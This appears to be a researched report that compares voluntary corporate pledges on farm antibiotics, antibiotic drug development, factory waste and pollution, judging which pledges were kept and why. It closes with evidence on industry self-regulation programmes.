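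The bakery-café chain Panera made a similar pledge around the same time as Chick-fil-A, according to NPR's *Chick-fil-A will begin using some antibiotics in its chicken again* (2024). Panera has also loosened its policy because of limited supply, according to a brief summary in Sumability's *Chick-fil-A to Allow Some Antibiotic Use in Chicken Supply in 2024*.

Customers who wanted chicken raised without any antibiotics lost that assurance when Tyson and Chick-fil-A changed their standards. The effect on human medicine should be much smaller, because both companies kept their ban on medically important drugs. Chick-fil-A says the USDA audits its suppliers against the new standard.

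### McDonald's and the beef targets

McDonald's kept its main promise on American chicken. By 2017 it was serving chicken raised without antibiotics important to human medicine, according to *McDonald's Corporation*, a profile by FAIRR, an investor network that studies livestock farming. In its other main markets, the company promised only to eliminate the antibiotics that the World Health Organization ranks as most critical for people. The company's *Goal Performance & Reporting* says it achieved this in 2026, before its end-of-2027 deadline. An outside firm collects the data from producers. Vets can still prescribe other medically important antibiotics once they have diagnosed a disease.

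McDonald's beef pledge went much less well. In December 2018 the company said that by the end of 2020 "we will establish reduction targets for medically important antibiotics" in its ten largest beef-sourcing countries. It also said it would report progress from 2022, according to High Plains Journal's *Using our scale for good*. McDonald's missed the 2020 deadline and set the targets two years late, calling them targets for "responsible use".

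McDonald's set U.S. limits of 35 milligrams of medically important antibiotics per kilogram of beef cattle and 50 for dairy cattle, with no deadline. It argued that blanket reduction goals may simply lead to less use, while exact levels let producers adjust treatment to what their animals need. Agri-Pulse's *McDonald's shifts to responsible usage targets in beef antibiotic use* quotes Lena Brook of the environmental group NRDC, who accused the company of using the pandemic to backtrack.

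The limits are fairly ambitious. NRDC put average use in American beef cattle at 161.3 mg/kg, so reaching 35 mg/kg would mean a 78% cut. Farm Forward calculates that sales for all American cattle were only 61.6 mg/kg in 2024, presumably because it uses different cattle weights, but that figure would still require a 43% cut. The lack of a deadline is a bigger problem, because without one McDonald's can't be shown to have missed its target.

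McDonald's missed its original beef pledge in 2020 and weakened it in 2022. It now lists the goal as "Achieved", but the goal has become to establish "market-appropriate targets" and help collect data, so the company achieved it by setting targets rather than meeting them. The company's *Responsible Antibiotic Use* describes data systems that will help measure antibiotic use in the future.

### Grading the restaurants

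Several consumer, health and environmental groups, including NRDC, graded the antibiotic policies of the largest American restaurant chains in an annual scorecard, *Chain Reaction*. In the first edition, 20 of the 25 chains got an F and only Chipotle and Panera got an A, according to Center for Food Safety's *Fast Food on Drugs*. NRDC's *More Than Half of Top 25 Restaurant Chains Commit to Responsible Antibiotics* reports that 14 chains had acted on antibiotics in chicken by the third edition, up from nine a year earlier. The *Chain Reaction V Executive Summary* (2019) found that most of the 25 served only chicken raised without routine use of medically important antibiotics. It found limited improvement in policies for beef and none for pork or turkey.

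The groups then focused on beef, and the grades dropped. In the sixth edition, 12 of 20 chains got an F, according to CIDRAP's *Restaurant chains still failing on antibiotics in beef*.

The graders surveyed the chains and read their public statements, so they were judging company policies rather than practices on farms. McDonald's earned a C in 2019 largely because it promised to set targets for antibiotic use in beef, according to CIDRAP (2019). Companies also got better environmental ratings for announcing climate targets, regardless of what later happened to those targets.

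The scorecard came out every year through 2021, according to NRDC's *McDonald’s Quietly Updates Policies on Antibiotic Use in Beef Supplies*. It had therefore ended before McDonald's changed its beef goal and Chick-fil-A changed its chicken standard. It also never graded the outcome of Taco Bell's promise to cut medically important antibiotics in its beef by 25% by 2025. Taco Bell had reported no steps towards that goal in 2020, according to NRDC's *Most Restaurants Fail to Stop Antibiotic Overuse in Their Beef Supplies*. FAIRR still rates company policies by type of animal, but it writes for investors, and a public ranking of familiar restaurants probably puts more pressure on the chains.

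### Testing "raised without antibiotics" beef

To use a "raised without antibiotics" label, a meat company sends the USDA a description of its controls and a signed statement about how it raised the animals. The USDA does not require testing for antibiotics.

The premium for antibiotic-free meat gives producers a reason to cheat. Suppose a feedyard pays $100 extra for a steer raised without antibiotics and expects to sell it for $200 extra. If the steer falls ill and the feedyard openly treats it with antibiotics, the feedyard loses the $200 and has already spent the $100. It can keep the premium by treating the steer secretly, or by leaving it untreated if it survives, though the animal then suffers.

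Price and colleagues tested urine from cattle at one slaughterhouse that supplied the antibiotic-free market. Over seven months they sampled 699 animals from 312 lots (groups delivered together). These lots made up about 12% of the country's production of this beef. The rapid test could detect 17 antibiotics commonly given in feed and water. Fourteen of the 33 feedyards supplied at least one animal that tested positive. About 15% of the cattle were in lots with a positive test.

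The share of cattle that received antibiotics could be higher or lower than that 15%. The researchers tested an average of two animals from lots of about 122, so a positive lot may have contained many untreated animals, and a negative lot some treated ones. If a feedyard had treated a tenth of a lot, two random samples would include no treated animals 81% of the time. At three feedyards, every sample from several lots was positive, which is hard to explain as an isolated mistake. Price told CIDRAP (*Testing finds antibiotics in 'Raised Without Antibiotics' cattle*) that the cause could be deliberate cheating or sloppy paperwork.

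The USDA then ran its own study, which was smaller but covered many more slaughterhouses. *Antibiotic Residues in Cattle Reported to Be Raised Without Antibiotics* (Lehotay, Michlig and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors randomly collected liver and kidney samples from 189 animals at 79 plants. The laboratory tested for 185 veterinary drugs and confirmed antibiotics in 37 animals, or 20%. Eleven samples contained monensin, an ionophore that the weaker label would have allowed, so at least 26 animals, or 14%, had residues of other antibiotics.

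In August 2024 the department responded with a new guideline recommending that companies routinely test animals before slaughter or get outside certification that includes testing. The *Constituent Update* (2024) from FSIS, the USDA's food safety agency, also warned of enforcement against false claims and said the agency might later consider random sampling or new rules. It advised the plants with positive results to find the cause. But companies could still use the label without testing, and the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future's *Guideline on Substantiating Animal-Raising or Environment-Related Labeling Claims* (2024) urged the agency to require verification.

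The USDA's approval can even discourage checking. Price and colleagues explain that only the department can declare an approved label false or misleading, so a shop or restaurant can rely on the approval instead of testing the meat. These studies covered only beef. Chicken companies own their birds throughout, which removes some opportunities for cheating, but they lose money when they have to treat a flock and sell it without the label.

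### Did buyers change the chicken industry first?

The federal limits on medically important antibiotics took effect in January 2017, but chicken producers started changing their feed well before that. The share of chicken feed made for programmes that allowed any approved antibiotic fell from 47% in 2013 to 34% in 2015, according to Poultry Health Today. By 2017 it was 12%. The share made for "no antibiotics ever" programmes rose from 4% to 40% over about five years, according to The Poultry Site's *Rennier* (2018). The federal limits can't explain why producers gave up ionophores, because they covered only medically important drugs.

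The change in hatcheries is even better evidence for the influence of buyers. The share of chickens given antibiotics at hatcheries fell from 90% in 2013 to less than 1% in 2024, according to USPOULTRY's *Antibiotic Stewardship Within U.S. Poultry Production* (2025), an industry report. The FDA's Guidance 213 covered only drugs in feed and water, while hatcheries inject them into eggs or newly hatched birds. Restaurants had demanded much less of turkey producers, and the share for turkeys fell only from 97% to about 45%. Turkeys also live longer and get ill more often than chickens, but these differences matter less on the day the birds hatch.

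Buyers may still have been following the regulator's lead. The FDA had published Guidance 213 two months before Chick-fil-A made its pledge, so chicken producers knew that limits were coming. Most likely, the FDA started the change and buyers pushed chicken producers much further than the agency had asked.

That progress may not have lasted. Sales of medically important antibiotics for chickens rose by 79% in 2024, the largest percentage increase for any type of animal, according to EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications*. Tyson had switched to a weaker label just before the rise, and Chick-fil-A did so the same year. The new label still bans medically important antibiotics, and the sales figure excludes ionophores, so the switch cannot have directly caused the rise if companies followed their new standard.

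The industry blames disease for the rise in antibiotic use. Its data show no tetracycline in chicken feed since 2019, but rising use of some antibiotics in drinking water since 2020. That pattern fits treating sick flocks better than a return to routine use in feed. However, the companies supplied the data voluntarily, and critics doubt that disease could explain such a large rise.

The jump in chickens also started from a very low level. Farm Forward calculates that sales per kilogram of chicken were 20.4 mg in 2016 and 9.2 mg in 2024. They must have been about 5 mg in 2023, so the jump reversed roughly a quarter of the earlier reduction. From 2016 to 2024, sales per kilogram fell by 55% for chickens, 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs. Chicken producers have therefore kept most of their reduction so far, but the pledges did not prevent the rise. A restaurant's standard covers only the chicken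 it buys, so a producer can still treat a sick flock with medically important drugs and sell it to another buyer.

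## Pledges where the market does not pay: drug companies and antibiotic resistance

Farmers and restaurants that promised to cut antibiotic use were helping existing drugs last longer. Bacteria still become resistant eventually, so doctors also need new drugs. In 2016, much of the pharmaceutical industry promised to invest in them. A company that keeps this promise may well lose money, because doctors try to use a new antibiotic as little as possible.

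### Why a new antibiotic loses money

Developing a drug can take 10 to 15 years and cost more than $1 billion, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss inaction threatens global antibiotic development push*. A company normally recovers that cost by selling as much of the drug as it can. But to slow resistance, doctors save the best new antibiotics for infections that older ones can't cure. Henry Skinner, who runs a fund backed by drug companies, compares antibiotics to fire extinguishers in CIDRAP's *AMR Action Fund head aims to boost innovation, funds for new antibiotics*. People want extinguishers in place before a fire starts, but a company that earned money only when they were used would struggle to survive.

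*Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation* (Goh, McEnany and colleagues, 2025) tracks G7 and EU sales of two of the most successful recent antibiotics and compares those sales with an estimate of what a drug must earn each year for ten years to make antibiotic research worthwhile.

| Year on the market | Ceftazidime-avibactam (from 2015) | Cefiderocol (from 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | $9 million |
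| Second | $31 million | $71 million |
| Third | $63 million | $137 million |
| Fourth | $126 million | $184 million |
| Fifth | $169 million | $219 million |
| Five-year total | $409 million | $620 million |
| Five-year target | $1,413 million | $1,578 million |

If a company spent $1 billion developing a drug that sold like ceftazidime-avibactam, and making and marketing it took 40% of revenue, the company would have recovered about $245 million after five years. Sales of ceftazidime-avibactam passed the annual target in the seventh year, but a small company may not last that long. Achaogen won American approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy shortly afterwards.

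A large company can afford to wait, but it can usually earn more from other drugs. A drug launched in 2024 that met the target of $363 million a year would be only the 230th best-selling patented medicine in the world. The target is uncertain, with a range of $258 million to $562 million. Kevin Outterson, who produced the original estimate, also runs CARB-X, which funds antibiotic research. But the problem is clear from the sales figures alone, and those are before rebates, so the companies probably received even less.

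### What the companies promised at Davos

On 21 January 2016, 85 companies and nine industry associations launched a declaration on drug resistance at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to EFPIA's *Combating antimicrobial resistance*. Imperial College London's *Industry calls for more public funding to tackle drug resistance* lists their three commitments, which were to work to reduce resistance, invest in research, and improve access to antibiotics. As listed there, none has an amount or a deadline.

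In return, the companies called on governments to fund a "sustainable and predictable market" for antibiotics, as National Geographic reported. They also welcomed a British review's proposal that governments pay lump sums for new antibiotics and restrict their use.

This was a reasonable request. If a company earns money from each dose, its promise to invest in new antibiotics conflicts with its promise to slow resistance, because limiting use reduces the return on the investment. Companies also faced little legal threat to push them into research, since a government can hardly order a company to discover a drug the way it can ban a cigarette advertisement. In Segerson's model, a pledge made without such a threat has to cover its cost through other benefits, such as goodwill and subsidies.

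The industry's international federation, IFPMA, led the follow-up work, which included a roadmap later that year, according to AMR Review's *Declaration by the Pharmaceutical, Biotechnology and Diagnostics Industries on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016). In 2017 companies formed the AMR Industry Alliance to drive and measure progress. Its roughly 100 members supply nearly a third of the world's antibiotics. The Alliance funded its fourth progress report, which the research institute RAND Europe wrote. AMR Industry Alliance's *2025 Year in Review* still lists investment in research as a commitment but gives no amount.

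### The companies that left

The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, has compared drug companies' efforts against resistance since 2018. The British government, the Wellcome Trust and two investment firms fund its work. The foundation's *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark* found that seven large research companies had 35% fewer projects in development than five years earlier. Only GSK, Otsuka and Shionogi were still working on innovative medicines against resistant infections. GSK had 30 of the 60 remaining projects.

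Merck signed the Davos Declaration, but its pipeline shrank by 85% between the 2021 and 2026 editions of the Access to Medicine Foundation's benchmark, according to the foundation's *Glimmers of progress, but drug resistance is outpacing industry-wide efforts* (2026). Regulators approved one of its vaccines in that time, which explains only a little of the fall. Merck still has two projects, so it is hard to say that it broke its promise to invest in research. Johnson & Johnson's pipeline shrank by 64%, and in 2023 the company stopped its research on vaccines and infectious diseases.

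Smaller companies have partly filled the gap. Six of the eight that the Foundation assessed were developing innovative medicines. But small companies are fragile. The Foundation dropped a ninth, Pulmocide, from its planned assessment after the company ended the trial of its only relevant drug in January 2026. Large and small companies together had just 15 innovative candidates, although regulators had recently approved three innovative antibiotics, from GSK, Innoviva and Iterum.

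ReAct, a group that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, criticised an earlier Benchmark for a "glass half full" approach that highlighted good examples while big companies were withdrawing. The 2026 edition still ranks companies and praises best practice, but it reports the withdrawals prominently.

### A shared fund

In July 2020 more than 20 drug companies launched the AMR Action Fund, which aimed to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030, according to CARB-X's *New AMR Action Fund steps in to save collapsing antibiotic pipeline*. They promised about $1 billion, an average of less than $50 million each. The total is roughly the cost of developing one antibiotic from scratch, but it should pay for more than one because the fund backs drugs that have already reached clinical trials.

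A promise to pay into a shared fund is easier for a company to keep than a promise to do research alone, because the company knows its rivals are paying too. Skinner told CIDRAP that the companies have no say in which drugs the fund chooses. He hoped that the companies, which have the global reach to sell a new drug, would eventually buy the small firms the fund supports.

The AMR Action Fund first invested in Adaptive Phage Therapeutics and Venatorx, according to pharmaphorum's *Pharma-backed antibiotic fund makes first investments*. It has also invested in the Chinese company TenNor, according to CIDRAP's *Report highlights progress in efforts to incentivize antibiotic R&D*. These investments don't show how much of the $1 billion the fund has spent, or how many of the drugs will reach patients. The fund still states its original aim and has about four years left to achieve it.

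Even if the fund succeeds, the companies it backs will have to sell their drugs in the market that bankrupted Achaogen. The fund's backers admitted at the launch that it would be futile without changes to how health systems pay for antibiotics, according to Citeline's *Big Pharma's $1Bn Antibiotic Development Fund Offers 'Breathing Room' For Reimbursement Fix*. Skinner later called the fund "a partial and temporary stopgap" in Global Cause's *Biotech investment aims to tackle global AMR crisis*, a sponsored interview.

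### Antibiotics in factory waste

Factories that make antibiotics can release them into rivers, where they favour resistant bacteria. Patients excrete most of the antibiotics in the environment, but concentrations near a factory can be much higher. The industry's limit for each drug is its predicted no-effect concentration, the level below which scientists expect the drug neither to promote resistance nor to harm aquatic life.

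The Alliance drew up a framework for managing this waste in 2018 and turned it into a formal standard in 2022 with BSI, Britain's standards body. Since 2023 BSI has inspected manufacturers and certified individual products. By the end of 2025 it had certified 100 products, made in more than 20 countries. Members must work towards the standard, but they don't have to get their products certified.

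In 2021 the AMR Industry Alliance reported that its members had assessed about 85% of their own sites, and that just over three-quarters of those fully met the framework, according to Reuters' *Antibiotic drugmakers take steps to self-impose environmental safeguards*. So about 65% of members' own sites were known to comply. In its fourth progress report, the Alliance put compliance at over 90% for members' own factories and over 50% for their suppliers.

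The suppliers' figure matters more because other firms owned 82% of the manufacturing sites in an earlier Access to Medicine Foundation analysis. If that share applied to the Alliance's members, overall compliance would be under 60%. The discharge limits are also harder to meet than the framework. Only 40% of suppliers' products met those limits, according to Alliance figures cited in the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Some companies take stronger action to curb AMR at manufacturing sites* (2026).

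The Foundation's own assessment covered 17 companies. Seven reported that all the antibiotics they made themselves met the limits, and three of these (Aurobindo, GSK and Sandoz) reported the same for their suppliers. The number of companies reporting on suppliers rose from four in 2021 to eight in 2026. Two of the eight, Hikma and Sandoz, were not in the earlier edition, so some of the increase comes from a change in the companies assessed.

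Companies measure compliance in the river, after it has diluted their wastewater. Suppose the limit for a drug is 0.5 micrograms per litre and a factory's wastewater contains 20. If the river dilutes it a hundredfold, the concentration falls to 0.2 and the factory complies, although its wastewater is at 40 times the limit. Three such factories on the same stretch of river would bring the concentration to 0.6, which is above the limit, even though each one complies on its own. The World Health Organization recommends measuring at the end of the pipe, but none of the 17 companies reports doing so.

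Companies have made more progress on waste than on research. Treating wastewater costs far less than developing a drug, and a company can do it without waiting for governments to change how they pay for antibiotics. Regulators and public buyers, including some in China and India, are also tightening their rules.

### Sales bonuses and access

A company can encourage overuse by paying its sales staff more when doctors prescribe more antibiotics. It can avoid this by separating bonuses from sales volumes or by not using sales staff for these drugs. The Foundation found clear evidence that seven of the 17 companies did one or the other as their main practice in 2026. Another six did so in part, or only for some products or countries.

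In 2021 the Foundation counted ten companies with such a policy as their main practice. The drop from ten to seven may overstate the retreat, because the Foundation replaced two of the 17 companies between editions and says companies have largely kept up their efforts. But progress has clearly slowed at some companies. In 2021 Abbott and Merck reported trials of bonuses unconnected to sales volume in some countries. In 2026 no company gave an update on its trials, so they are much like lapsed pledges. One company now ties a larger share of bonuses to sales volume. The Foundation can't name it because of a confidentiality agreement, so the company faces no public pressure to change.

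Companies have also been slow to make new antibiotics available in poorer countries. The large companies' patented medicines were registered in an average of 16 of 113 low- and middle-income countries, up from 11 in 2021. Sales of a drug that doctors rarely use may never cover the cost of registering it. Shionogi addressed this problem for cefiderocol by working with the non-profit GARDP, which arranged for an Indian company, Orchid Pharma, to make the drug for 135 countries.

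### How governments pay

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pays a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, however many doses it uses, so the company has no reason to push sales. A pilot began paying for ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol in July 2022, up to £10 million a year each. In 2024 the government made the scheme permanent and raised the maximum to £23.7 million. New contracts should start in 2027, according to *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026).

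Goh and colleagues divided the revenue target among countries according to the size of their economies. The table shows how far each country fell short of its share for the two drugs combined in 2024.

| Country | How it supports new antibiotics | Shortfall in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Fixed annual fee | None |
| Italy | Dedicated fund, adopted in 2025 | None |
| United States | Ordinary sales | $4 million |
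| France | Changes to drug reimbursement | $19 million |
| Canada | Testing incentives | $22 million |
| Germany | Changes to drug reimbursement | $35 million |
| Japan | Small pilot scheme | $54 million |

Britain met its share because of the fee, assuming the NHS paid the maximum. Italy met its share through higher use, probably because resistant infections are more common there. Japan met almost none of its share, even though Shionogi is a Japanese company.

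Sweden guarantees companies a minimum revenue, but the guarantee adds at most about €358,000 for each drug. That may persuade a company to keep a drug available in Sweden, but it does little to pay for research. In December 2025, the EU provisionally agreed to give the developer of a new antibiotic a voucher for extra market protection on another drug. Governments would spend nothing up front, but health systems would wait longer for cheap copies of that other drug.

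A larger revenue guarantee does not have to be very expensive, because the government pays only the difference between sales and the target. For ceftazidime-avibactam, Italy would have paid $14 million in each of the first three years, $2 million in the fourth and nothing after that.

Britain's maximum fee is about $30 million a year, which is more than the country's share of the target but only about 8% of the total a new drug needs. The fee has gone to drugs already on sale when the pilot began, so it can't yet show whether such payments lead companies to develop more antibiotics.

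### Who failed whom

The companies told governments in 2016 that they needed a better market, and most governments were slow to provide one. By the end of 2024, Britain was the only country to have made a substantial payment that didn't depend on sales. Michael Oberreiter of Roche, which is still developing a new class of antibiotic, told Swissinfo that companies would leave the field without incentives from wealthy countries. The companies that have already left can fairly say that governments did too little.

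Governments can reply that the companies never specified what they would do in return. If a pledge names neither the payment required nor the research it would buy, nobody can tell when the condition has been met. Constellation Energy's promise of clean power "subject to policy support" has the same weakness, and AI safety policies that depend on what rivals do could have it too. GSK, Otsuka and Shionogi also continued innovative research in the same poor market, so the lack of payment made leaving attractive but did not force companies to leave. Access to Medicine Foundation's *Turning the tides on AMR* (2026) reports that some investors now want companies to lead without waiting for governments.

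Governments face a free-rider problem of their own, since a new antibiotic can help patients everywhere, whichever country paid for it. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss companies Basilea, BioVersys and Roche benefit from other countries' funding and incentives, while Switzerland won't offer its own until 2029 at the earliest.

A more precise condition would make it easier to see whether the company or the governments had failed. A company could promise to keep three antibiotic programmes running if the G7 and EU governments guaranteed $363 million a year for each drug that met an agreed medical need. The company would clearly break its promise if it closed a programme after the governments paid. If they didn't pay, it could close the programmes without breaking its promise, and voters could see that their governments had declined to provide the money.

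## What separates kept pledges from abandoned ones

Drug companies made more progress on factory waste, which is relatively cheap to clean up, than on antibiotic research. Cost may explain much of the record in other industries too. The table below compares 15 pledges on cost and four other features. It leaves out pledges that are not yet due, such as near-zero methane by 2030, and mandatory rules, such as Denmark's yellow cards.

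### Fifteen pledges compared

The entries follow these rules:

- Cost is high if keeping the promise meant losing sales or paying substantially more every year, and low if the company could carry on much as before.
- A measure is clear if an outsider could tell whether the company had done what it promised, by the date it promised.
- Verification counts only if it covered what the company did, and not just what its policy said.
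- Bad publicity and unhappy customers don't count as a backstop.
- Rivals are covered if firms with most of the market accepted the same terms.

A question mark means that the entry is doubtful.

| Pledge | Cost | Clear measure and date | Verification | Backstop | Rivals covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarette advertising code, 1964 | Low? | Partly | Yes, then no | Yes, then no | Yes | Enforcement dropped |
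| Philip Morris leaves youth magazines, 2000 | Low | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | Kept? |
| British tobacco agreement, 1994 | Low? | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | Kept? |
| Corporate climate targets for 2020 | Mixed | Yes | No? | No | No | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% lapsed |
| BP's cut in oil and gas output | High | Yes | Yes? | No | No | Weakened, then withdrawn |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | High? | Partly | No? | No | Partly | Closed |
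| US antibiotic labels, 2013 | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Danish halt to growth promoters | Low? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Dutch farm antibiotic targets | High? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | First met, second missed |
| British farm antibiotic targets for 2024 | Mixed | Yes | Partly | No? | Yes | Met in three of five sectors |
| Tyson drops human antibiotics, 2015 | Low? | Yes | No? | No | Partly | Kept? |
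| Chick-fil-A's "no antibiotics ever" | High | Yes | Yes? | No | No | Weakened |
| McDonald's beef targets | High? | Yes | No | No | No | Missed, then weakened |
| Drug companies' research promise, 2016 | High | No | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear, but research shrank |
| Drug companies' factory waste | Low | Partly | Partly | Partly? | Partly | Partly kept |

Companies kept five of the seven low-cost pledges and partly kept a sixth, but did not clearly keep any of the six high-cost ones in full. The Dutch farmers came closest, and theirs was the only high-cost pledge with a backstop.

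The cost entries are the easiest to get wrong, because a pledge can look more expensive once a company has abandoned it. If the Danish halt and the British tobacco agreement were both counted as high-cost, companies would have kept three of five low-cost pledges and two of eight high-cost ones. Low-cost pledges would still have been kept more often, but the difference would be smaller.

Having a clear measure doesn't separate kept pledges from abandoned ones. Eleven of the 15 pledges had one, including those that BP and Chick-fil-A retreated from. The measures did make those retreats obvious. Merck's promise to invest in research had no clear measure, so nobody can say for certain whether the company broke it.

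Companies seem more likely to keep a pledge when it also covers their rivals. Of the six pledges that bound most of an industry, companies kept three, met some of the targets in two and abandoned one. BP, Chick-fil-A and McDonald's made their pledges alone, and all three retreated from them. Philip Morris also acted alone and apparently kept its pledge on magazine advertising, but magazines were a small part of its marketing.

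A backstop stayed in place for four of the pledges, and none of them failed outright. But three of the four were also cheap, so we can't tell from the table which feature mattered. Studies that compare companies that made a pledge with similar companies that didn't provide better evidence on this.

### Responsible Care, with and without a comparison group

The American chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in the decade around the launch of Responsible Care. That figure alone makes the code look successful. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tests it by following 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using legally required reports of their releases. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

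Firms that joined tended to be dirtier than similar firms, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Members improved more slowly than non-members after joining, in the simplest comparison. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their results are stronger evidence that the code didn't help than that it did harm.

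This is unsurprising given the code's design. It called for firms to reduce waste but set no target, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members used the phrase "velvet glove, but no iron fist" to describe how it treated members that fell short.

The code may have helped more than a comparison of members with non-members shows. Non-members began to improve faster after it started, and King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn public attention to them.

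Another difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. A firm that found pollution hard to cut might have joined to get help, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if a company faces strict local rules at its New Jersey plant, joining becomes more attractive for the whole company, but those rules shouldn't directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plants of such companies pollute more or less than others, membership is a likely cause.

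A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in a voluntary industry code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of progress.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. A company under pressure in New Jersey might also move dirty production to Louisiana, raising pollution there whether or not the company had joined. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

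*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), in which the same two economists applied a similar method to 2,963 plants, found that membership did make accidents less likely. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and can injure its staff, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, so members may have followed only the parts of the code that benefited them.

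Responsible Care has required independent certification of all its members since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Tuck School of Business reports that a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

### Halving toxic releases in the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They set no individual targets that the EPA could enforce and faced no penalty for dropping out. By the agency's count, the country reached the 50% goal a year early.

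Much of that reduction had other causes. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the reduction up to then came before the programme existed and that 26% came from companies that never joined. Depending on how far those two groups overlap, participants' cuts after the programme began made up between 34% and 60% of the total. A treaty to protect the ozone layer also covered two of the 17 chemicals, so companies had to cut those anyway.

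Researchers disagree about the rest. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Some of the plants had also made their own commitment to the EPA, but they did not cut their releases any more than the others. If head offices ordered cuts at every plant, however, this comparison would not show the programme's effect. Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had not joined and found that participation reduced releases. A third study left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that participants' emissions rose.

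### Small effects in energy programmes

Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* summarises seven case studies in the United States, Europe and Japan, which provide the most useful comparison of programmes with strong and weak incentives. The estimated effects ranged from zero to 28%, and the 33/50 programme had the largest. All the energy programmes had effects of 10% or less, and most were closer to 5%.

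Denmark's agreements, which made companies repay a tax rebate if they broke their promises, reduced energy use by 2% to 8%. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census data to compare members of Climate Wise, an American programme that offered advice and recognition, with similar manufacturers that had not joined. The programme had little or no effect on fuel use and slightly raised electricity use, though that increase had disappeared after two years.

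By 2000, German industry had met most of its targets for 2005. Only the cement industry had enough data from before the pledge for a proper test of the pledge's effect, and its fuel efficiency improved about as fast under the pledge as it had over the previous two decades.

Programmes with stronger incentives had slightly larger effects on each participant, but their main advantage was that more companies joined. Britain's climate agreements, which offered relief from an energy tax, covered about 12,000 sites and almost 44% of industrial emissions. A 5% cut across 44% of emissions lowers the total by 2.2%, compared with 0.5% if the cut covers only a tenth of emissions.

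Even these gains may not last. Morgenstern and Pizer point out in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the most cooperative firms join first and make their most profitable improvements early.

*Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found disappointing results, partly because programmes set weak goals and some members ignored them. *Motivating without Mandates* concludes that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation, and that even their measurable effects are usually small.

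Farmers in Denmark and the Netherlands cut antibiotic use by much more than 5%. Part of the reason may be that energy is expensive, so companies had already made many of the easy cuts in energy use, while antibiotics were cheap and farmers were giving them to many animals that hardly needed them.

### Two ways to ask food companies for less

Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who launched England's Responsibility Deal, said partnership could achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* reports. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign its alcohol pledges. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, the weak measures and the unclear enforcement.

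*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* extends the earlier estimate for physical activity to the Deal's other areas, again without a comparison group.

| Area | Actions the Deal probably brought about |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

One business representative told the evaluators that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

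An earlier British programme on salt was also voluntary but much more specific. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency published targets for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in products with its own database and used urine tests to measure how much people ate. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. These are among the better results, there was again no comparison group, and the agency ran a publicity campaign at the same time. Still, the agency had evidence that the food had changed, which was mostly lacking for the Responsibility Deal.

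Salt pledges elsewhere have had less consistent results. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (2025) reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in four countries. Six measured salt in food, with mixed results. The few clearly positive findings on other outcomes came from single studies without a comparison group.

### Checking and punishing are different jobs

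Some pledges have had verification without a backstop, and others a backstop without verification.

BP and Chick-fil-A openly weakened their pledges and faced no legal penalty, and most of the UN's methane alerts go unanswered. Better information would not have changed much in these cases, because nobody with the power to act was using the information already available.

Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, states could sue a company for targeting young people but had no system for detecting it. The US Department of Agriculture could likewise act against false "raised without antibiotics" labels but did not require testing.

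America's nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Leaving punishment to the regulator avoided a legal obstacle, since competition law often limits how far an industry association can punish its members. But there were few nuclear operators and they hardly competed with one another, so none of them had much to lose by cooperating.

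In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Factories that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment, which complicates the argument for threats. Factories with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to keep their promise.

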